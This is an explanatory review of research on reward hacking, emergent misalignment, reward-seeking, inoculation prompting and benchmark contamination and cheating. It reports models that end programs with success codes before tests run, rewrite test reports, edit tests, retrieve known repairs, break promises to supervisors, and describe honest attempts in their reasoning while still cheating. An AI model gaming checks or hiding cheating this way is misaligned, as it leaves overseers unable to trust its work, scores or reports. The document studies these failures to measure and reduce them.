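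Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also cause unrelated kinds, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original demonstration, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

Anthropic tested whether reward hacking has a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). A team at the UK's AI Security Institute reproduced the study, and its report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom), describes the set-up. The researchers told a model about certain exploits, either in its prompt or by adding synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, to its training text. They then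 trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those exploits worked. One exploit ended the program with a success code before the tests could run, and another changed the test report so that every result read "passed". Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

Anthropic then gave the model safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misbehaviour in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agentic evaluations, where the model carries out a task instead of just answering a question. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and ties some behaviour to features of the training tasks. Safety training in chats can correct the general tendencies but leave the behaviour learned in coding environments.

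In their own experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. On standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. But when asked to answer in the form of Python code, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Training on 10,000 helpful chats after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, worked much better. The rate with the Python format was then 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without it.

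The reproduction by Golechha and colleagues suggests that the wider effect of reward hacking varies considerably between models. They used four open-weight models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. Misbehaviour elsewhere was inconsistent. Olmo 32B, for example, framed a colleague in 27 per cent of runs of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 1.2 per cent of a set of general questions. GPT-OSS 120B showed little increase in misbehaviour, and in one version of the experiment it misbehaved less than before.

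In two of the four models, the synthetic documents increased misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began, so rewarded cheating may not explain the whole increase in those models. Anthropic had not found this early increase in its own model.

Golechha and colleagues also found that the KL penalty had an unexpected side effect. Without a penalty, Olmo 32B reasoned openly about its exploits. With one, it still cheated, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. It also misbehaved less elsewhere, perhaps because it had memorised the exploit instead of reasoning its way there. A penalty that limits misbehaviour elsewhere could therefore make the cheating harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

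### Whether reward becomes a goal

Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, but Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this does not mean a model will end up wanting a high score. Reward makes the actions that led to it more likely, and those actions need not have involved any thought of reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to it, most of which were about the friends, the shop and the food.

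In another of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but has no particular reason to press it, because training has never rewarded decisions aimed at the button.

Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward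 assume that the agent explores far more widely than a real one would. An agent that never tries a rewarding action is not trained to repeat it, just as a person who never tries cocaine does not become addicted to it.

Cotra (2022) and Carlsmith (2023) set out the opposing concern, that training could produce a model that cares about whatever generates its reward. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, developed the argument with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Varied training should most strengthen a model's tendency to work out what the grader rewards, because this helps on nearly every task, while a trick for one coding task earns no reward on most others. When the grader rewards something the developer did not intend, training directly favours following the grader. When the grader rewards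 the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model scores as well as one that follows the developer's intentions, so training cannot penalise it.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a model already considers reward when training begins. Turner accepts that an agent can come to value reward if it already makes decisions with reward in mind, because training strengthens those decisions. The essay also allows that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task, and says Turner had not yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. Current models start that way and train on a broad range of tasks. They also learn about graders in pretraining, so they need not discover the idea by accident, as the robot would.

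There is plenty of evidence that models reason about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the Apollo and OpenAI study, describes a case where a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4". Højmark and colleagues report that two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in training reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite an Anthropic report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

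A model's reasoning is an unreliable measure of whether a grader influences its behaviour, because the model can mention a grader and then ignore it, or take account of a grader without mentioning it. A monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

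### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour shifts when they change its beliefs about the grader. They cannot simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test. When they tried this with GPT-5.5, it recognised the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

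They therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, training manuals and company memos, that presented invented preferences as fact. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because the fine-tuned model might have copied the behaviour.

Planting one preference was not enough to show that a model was pursuing reward. A model that adopts a style after learning that the grader likes it may instead assume that users like it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a particular coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

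The final method gives the grader and another authority opposite preferences. For instance, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

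A model that ignores both preferences should have a gap near zero, and one that follows users should have a negative gap. To test the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

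They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies from successive points in training) of an o3 run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including realistic agentic programming.

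Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
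| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though its developer supposedly wanted the task finished. This makes its honesty hard to rely on, because it might stop being honest if it concluded that the grader no longer rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model had to choose whether to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

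The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. The average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it, while the gap for Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned test editing, so a narrow habit of editing tests cannot easily explain why these models came to follow the grader's coding style preferences more closely. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

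The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The checkpoints studied had no safety training and were not the model OpenAI released. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, but the researchers checked this and several other explanations for the increase and found none adequate.

### The failure to replicate on Olmo 3

Outsiders can repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 because its developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. vigji tried this during a training course and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 4, 2026).

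The two experiments differed in several ways, any of which could explain the result. Højmark and colleagues tested an OpenAI model at four points in a run devoted to capabilities, while vigji compared Olmo 3, an open model, before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 also goes through preference training with DPO before that stage, which might affect how it responds to graders. OpenAI's run probably involved much more reinforcement learning, which would matter if reward-seeking develops slowly. A difference between the models themselves could also explain the result, given that Kimi K2.5 changed much less than gpt-oss-120b.

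A null result from this method on a new model is also hard to interpret because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, it could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that training did not instil the planted beliefs. They had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Models sometimes recalled the invented preferences correctly when asked but not while coding.

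*tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo said that it might be in an evaluation. This is compatible with vigji's result, because noticing a test is different from deferring to whoever marks it. Awareness of tests may be able to grow without reward-seeking, or it may grow before reward-seeking does.

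The Olmo result is good evidence that this kind of training does not always produce measurable reward-seeking, but it is weak evidence against the increase in o3. A stronger test would vary the amount and type of reinforcement learning within one model family. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework might help explain why the two models differ.

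### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what a model learns from a flawed reward without fixing the reward. The developer identifies a bad behaviour that training might reward, such as editing tests, and adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or even requests it. Attempts that cheat still earn full reward during training. The developer removes the instruction before using the model, hoping that the bad behaviour will disappear too.

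*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as a way to improve what a model learns when better oversight would be expensive or impossible. Another paper with the same main title (Tan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is absent.

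MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation led to a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in the wider misbehaviour caused by reward hacking, and that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude. The model could still cheat during training, so the benefit came from changing what it learned from cheating.

One explanation is that the instruction changes what the act means. Editing a test is practice in disobedience if the model was told not to do it, but not if it had permission. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, by one of the researchers who introduced the method, describes it as turning a bad action into benign behaviour during training.

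Another explanation is that the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training has less to change. Anthropic found that the more strongly a prompt elicited a behaviour, the better it tended to inoculate against it, although the relationship was noisy. This explanation also fits the surprising success of the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in training on insecure code, since the prompt doesn't make the code benign.

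Developers can also penalise cheating directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation with two kinds of penalty for detected cheats, using a small Qwen model. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment where cheating was impossible. A penalty works only when a detector catches the cheat. Inoculation needs no detector, but the developer has to anticipate the behaviour.

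The main weakness of inoculation is that the behaviour may remain in the model and return in the right context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models claimed to be Hitler in 31 per cent of responses. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs. But when the researchers restored the instruction in testing, the rate rose to almost 100 per cent, and in some runs "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. Results varied a great deal between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt only very similar wording revived the persona.

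How a model responds to such prompts may be partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produces internal activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity of wording. Using an invented word that users are unlikely to type in the instruction does not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that ordinary synonyms of the word often still produced misaligned behaviour.

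These failures may be milder in commercial training, where models usually learn from their own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, then tested it with the inoculation instruction restored. The rate of misaligned answers to other questions reached 21.6 per cent when the false training answers came from a different model, but 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. These differences may partly explain why Anthropic had better results, but the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how often the problem occurs after reinforcement learning.

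In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the Apollo researchers predict that inoculation would slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it, because the model would less often be rewarded for knowingly ignoring its developer's wishes. But if the model had not noticed a conflict between the reward and those wishes, the instruction might draw attention to it and increase reward-seeking.

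### Telling a habit from a goal

The table shows how a model should respond to three changes if it has learned one trick, a general habit of cheating or reward-seeking.

| Change | One trick | General habit of cheating | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has an unfamiliar flaw | No cheating | Cheating | Cheating, if the model expects it to pay |
| The model learns that test results no longer count | Test editing continues | Cheating continues | The model turns to whatever does count |
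| The grader prefers a harmless style that users dislike | No effect | No effect | The model adopts the grader's style |

EleutherAI's experiment resembles the first row of the table, and the experiments on coding style test the last. Testing the middle row on the models that Redwood trained would be especially informative. If they kept editing tests after learning that nothing depended on the results, habit would be the better explanation, even though they follow the grader's preferences in other respects. A model can also act from fixed habits in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

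A reward-seeking model may seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, or as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing its goals. The second motive would be more dangerous, since the model would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that had lost its power. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably seek approval for its own sake, but the results so far are consistent with both motives. The proposed test is to change a model's beliefs about whether graders can affect its long-term goals, without changing its beliefs about what they reward.

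Planted beliefs may become less useful as models get better at recognising them. Researchers can instead alter a model's internal representation of the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests the model was using what it knew about the grader to earn reward, but does not show whether it valued the reward for its own sake.

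## Benchmark scores as a goal of development

Developers usually try to keep benchmark questions out of a model's training data, so a benchmark score does not directly change the model's weights the way a reward does. The score still affects the model, because developers use it to make decisions as they build it.

A team deciding how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text to train on might train several small models on different mixtures, run the same benchmarks on each, and use the best-scoring mixture for the full-size model. The benchmarks have then helped to select the training data, even if it contains no benchmark questions. Teams can tune training settings in the same way, and they also use benchmarks to choose between finished candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that a developer typically ends a project with several versions that are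 each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a well-known leaderboard can strongly influence which one becomes the official model.

Some teams watch benchmark scores while training is still running. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how a team at the AI company Poolside found that one reinforcement learning run's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, had risen 20 per cent over a weekend. Its score of about 64 per cent would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Other benchmarks did not show a similar jump, so the team suspected reward hacking, and found that the test environment still contained the later history of each project. A team that tracked only SWE-bench Pro might have mistaken this for its best run.

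Developers also cite benchmark scores when they launch a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model with results such as 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Even small differences attract attention. R&D World, for example, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 88.8, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 88.0. Singh and colleagues add that benchmarks influence research directions and funding. When the leading models approach the maximum score, developers move to a harder test, and the pressure to score well then applies to that test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes developers switching to that benchmark from the older SWE-bench Verified for this reason.

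### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified was especially vulnerable to contamination because it contains 500 real repairs from twelve popular Python projects, and many developers train models on code from those projects. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the answers and that many of the tests were faulty.

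OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a new setting that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced this setting.

To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the accepted repair and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it should not have had. An AI judge rated how much each answer revealed, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the accepted repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did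 so for one task when given only the task's ID.

This method shows that a model has seen a task, but not how much that raised its score. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but does not estimate the effect on the overall score.

The faulty tests increased the advantage a model could gain from contamination. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the task description did not specify. In one task, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that had memorised the original fix would use that name and pass, but a model that fixed the bug and chose another name would fail.

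The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If an uncontaminated model could solve none of these, it could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, so small differences between the leading models could easily come from what they had memorised.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because it found less contamination there and no model could reproduce a complete repair. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A model that scores 80.3 per cent fails fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests too lax to detect an incomplete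 repair. On the others, the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it or looked it up.

### Choosing the best of many versions

A score can also mislead when the developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result. Singh and colleagues studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each AI model, similar to a chess rating. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 20-point lead is expected to win about 53 per cent of comparisons.

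The study found that some companies tested several unreleased versions privately and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year.

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each measured score equals the true score plus a normally distributed error. The highest of the 27 scores will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true score. The figure is about 1.5 standard errors for 10 versions and 2.25 for 50. With 27 versions, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one scores more than a standard error too high. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, as in the earlier best-of-n example.

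The size of the standard error depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way. If these are 95 per cent confidence intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would gain about two standard errors, or 21 points. The 17-point difference between the two entries could easily be due to chance, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

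The leaderboard's operators dispute the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also objects to a simulation by Singh and colleagues, who report much larger gains of about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena says these numbers depend on how much the versions vary, and that the researchers chose the amount of variation arbitrarily.

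The estimate of 11 points is consistent with the calculation above. If the 50 versions were equally good, the estimate would imply a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 27 would gain about 10. Chance alone therefore adds perhaps 10 to 20 points, a small difference in quality that can still move a model several places in the ranking. New votes remove this error more slowly if the old ones still count. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 from after its release, pooling them would leave three-fifths of the original error.

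The operators also argue, as quoted by The Decoder, that testing before release is a good thing if it helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This is reasonable if people go on to use the chosen version, but the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered was different from the one it released openly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the open version to the leaderboard separately.

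Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena, and LMArena depends on developers' trust and cooperation. LMArena says any developer may test several versions, and that it had helped Cohere test more versions than OpenAI or xAI had tested.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

A benchmark can favour behaviour that users don't want even when its answers are correct, its test data is uncontaminated and its results are reported honestly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper argues that such false statements first arise in pretraining, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. It argues that they survive later training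 partly because most benchmarks reward guessing.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20 per cent confident in an answer therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but may have scored "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements.

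They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's probability of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A guess at 20 per cent confidence then scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 on average, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

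The table compares two versions of a model on 1,000 questions. Both can answer 600 correctly without guessing, and a guess on any of the other 400 has a 20 per cent chance of being correct.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 680 | 320 | 0 | 680 | −280 |
| Admits uncertainty | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

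On an ordinary benchmark, the version that makes 320 false statements scores 8 percentage points higher. If a team releases that version because of its score, the scoring rule has made the product less honest, even though it wasn't used in training. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that new benchmarks for false statements will help much on their own, because a model that admits uncertainty would still lose points on all the others. They want to change how the established benchmarks are scored.

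The mathematics is sound, but the paper does not measure how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. The right threshold also varies, since a wrong guess does far more harm in a prescription than in a pub quiz. Stating the threshold in each question partly addresses this, because a model can then learn to adjust its caution.

### Finding the answers during a test

A model that has never seen a benchmark can still look up the answers during the test, as the Qwen team's agents looked up known repairs during training. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, in which an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known repair, mostly from the public web, instead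 of working it out.

Cursor then hid each project's history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. The score of Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. If Opus 4.8 had failed all the tasks whose repairs it had earlier retrieved, its score would have dropped to about 32 per cent, so it seems to have solved roughly three-quarters of them without retrieving the repairs.

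Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found something similar in computer security. They gave 22 models 23 challenges from a public benchmark that required them to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and find hidden text. They counted searching for published solutions or looking for the hidden text in the test environment as cheating, and used an AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers to check for it. Of 210 passes, 78 (37.1 per cent) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. However, the instructions in this first round did not forbid looking up solutions, so some of these models broke no rule they had been given.

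The researchers repeated the tests with an instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, and again with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

| Instruction | Honest passes | Passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 78 |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 174 | 30 |
| List of forbidden actions and a warning | 174 | 11 |

The second row leaves out one model, whose run failed. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 honest passes and 11 by cheating to 20 honest passes and none by cheating, so it had often looked up solutions it could have found itself. With the stricter warning, it passed only 14. Instructions had a much clearer effect here than in METR's earlier tests of o3, which kept planning to cheat when asked not to. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating despite the warning.

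The largest audit to date suggests that this kind of cheating rose quickly and then fell. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. A violation was counted only if the record showed how the model got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected its grade or was meant to. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks compared, the share with violations rose from 24 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

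A task counted as a violation if any passing attempt at it was one, so these rates are higher than the share of attempts that were violations. The comparison covers only tasks that the models passed, and a model that stops cheating may fail a task, which then drops out of the count. This effect explains little of the fall for Anthropic's models, because the violation rate also fell from 66.7 to 11.1 per cent on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because access to the internet and to project histories varied between the tests and the newest models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat.

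The audits' results also differ for particular models. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports an audit by the company Datacurve, in which about 25 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's passes on SWE-bench Pro relied on the known repair. In Cursor's tests, blocking access to such repairs lowered the same model's score by less than one point. Both results could be right if the model mostly copied repairs it could have written itself, but differences in the set-up could also explain the gap.

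Cheating can make a measurement unusable. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Counting every detected cheating attempt as a failure gave about 11 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because few long tasks remained. METR considered none of the three estimates a reliable measure of the model's ability.

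These audits cover what models did, but a benchmark may have weaknesses that no model has yet used. BenchJack, an AI auditing tool that Wang and colleagues built to accompany their checklist for test designers, looks for such weaknesses before a test is run. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and built programs that got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The most damaging flaws affected every task, for example by letting an agent's work interfere with the program that graded it. These results show how high a dishonest score could go, but published scores may still be honest, because a model can leave a serious weakness unused, as GPT-6 Astra did on SWE-bench Pro.

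### Passing tests and doing useful work

Even when a model passes a benchmark's tests without cheating, its work may not be useful. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes that AI models had written for the benchmark's tasks. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had originally accepted and approved 68 per cent of them, so METR measured the models against that rate rather than 100 per cent.

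After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark score. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original fault. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code was of substantially lower quality.

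METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after getting comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models. The tasks are also a narrow sample of programming. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

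### The case that scores track real ability

Benchmarks with all these faults could still rank models in roughly the right order. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, support this. The table gives scores at each model's highest setting, before and after Cursor blocked access to the known repairs.

| Model | Open access | Access blocked |
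|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

The three Claude models keep their order, so the newer ones were better at the tasks. But the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 shrinks from about 15 points to 6, and Composer 2.5, which had been level with GPT-5.4, falls almost 4 points behind it. The open scores showed the direction of progress correctly but overstated its size, and they were unreliable for comparing models with similar scores.

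Agreement between benchmarks is a useful check when their weaknesses differ, but less so when they share a weakness. Poolside caught its exploit because only one score had jumped. METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol directly, so it used OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. But Cursor points out that SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual all take their tasks from public projects that end up in training data, so contamination could raise all three scores together.

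The strongest evidence for benchmarks is that real achievements have followed the scores. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and nobody could have looked up those answers. OpenAI also says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and the company abandoned it only when the best scores were around 80 per cent. A benchmark seems to be most useful while models still fail most of it. As scores approach the maximum, differences between the leading models increasingly reflect faulty tests, memorised answers and luck.

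### Private, renewed and audited tests

The most direct way to deal with contamination is to keep the tasks private. Cursor builds its own benchmark, CursorBench, from code that is not public. Jain notes that this lets agents search the web and use their tools as they would in real work, since the answers are not online. Experts write the tasks for GDPval in private, and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI describes this approach as expensive but increasingly necessary.

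Outsiders cannot check a private test for faulty tasks, and the company that owns it may also sell one of the models the test ranks. Keeping the test private also doesn't prevent selection from inflating the result. A developer that uses its private test to choose among 27 versions of a model will overestimate the winner, just as it would on a public leaderboard. It needs a second test, not used in the choice, to find out how good the winner is.

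Renewing the questions makes it harder to memorise answers. LMArena receives new prompts from visitors every day, but a developer can still learn the visitors' tastes, which change slowly. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts resembling the arena's, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the arena itself.

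LMArena has changed its rules since the dispute. Its May 2025 policy still allows developers to test several versions privately, but if a developer tests more than ten in parallel, the published score is provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after its release. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time, and to publish every score. If every score were published, readers could correct for selection because they would know how many versions the developer had chosen from.

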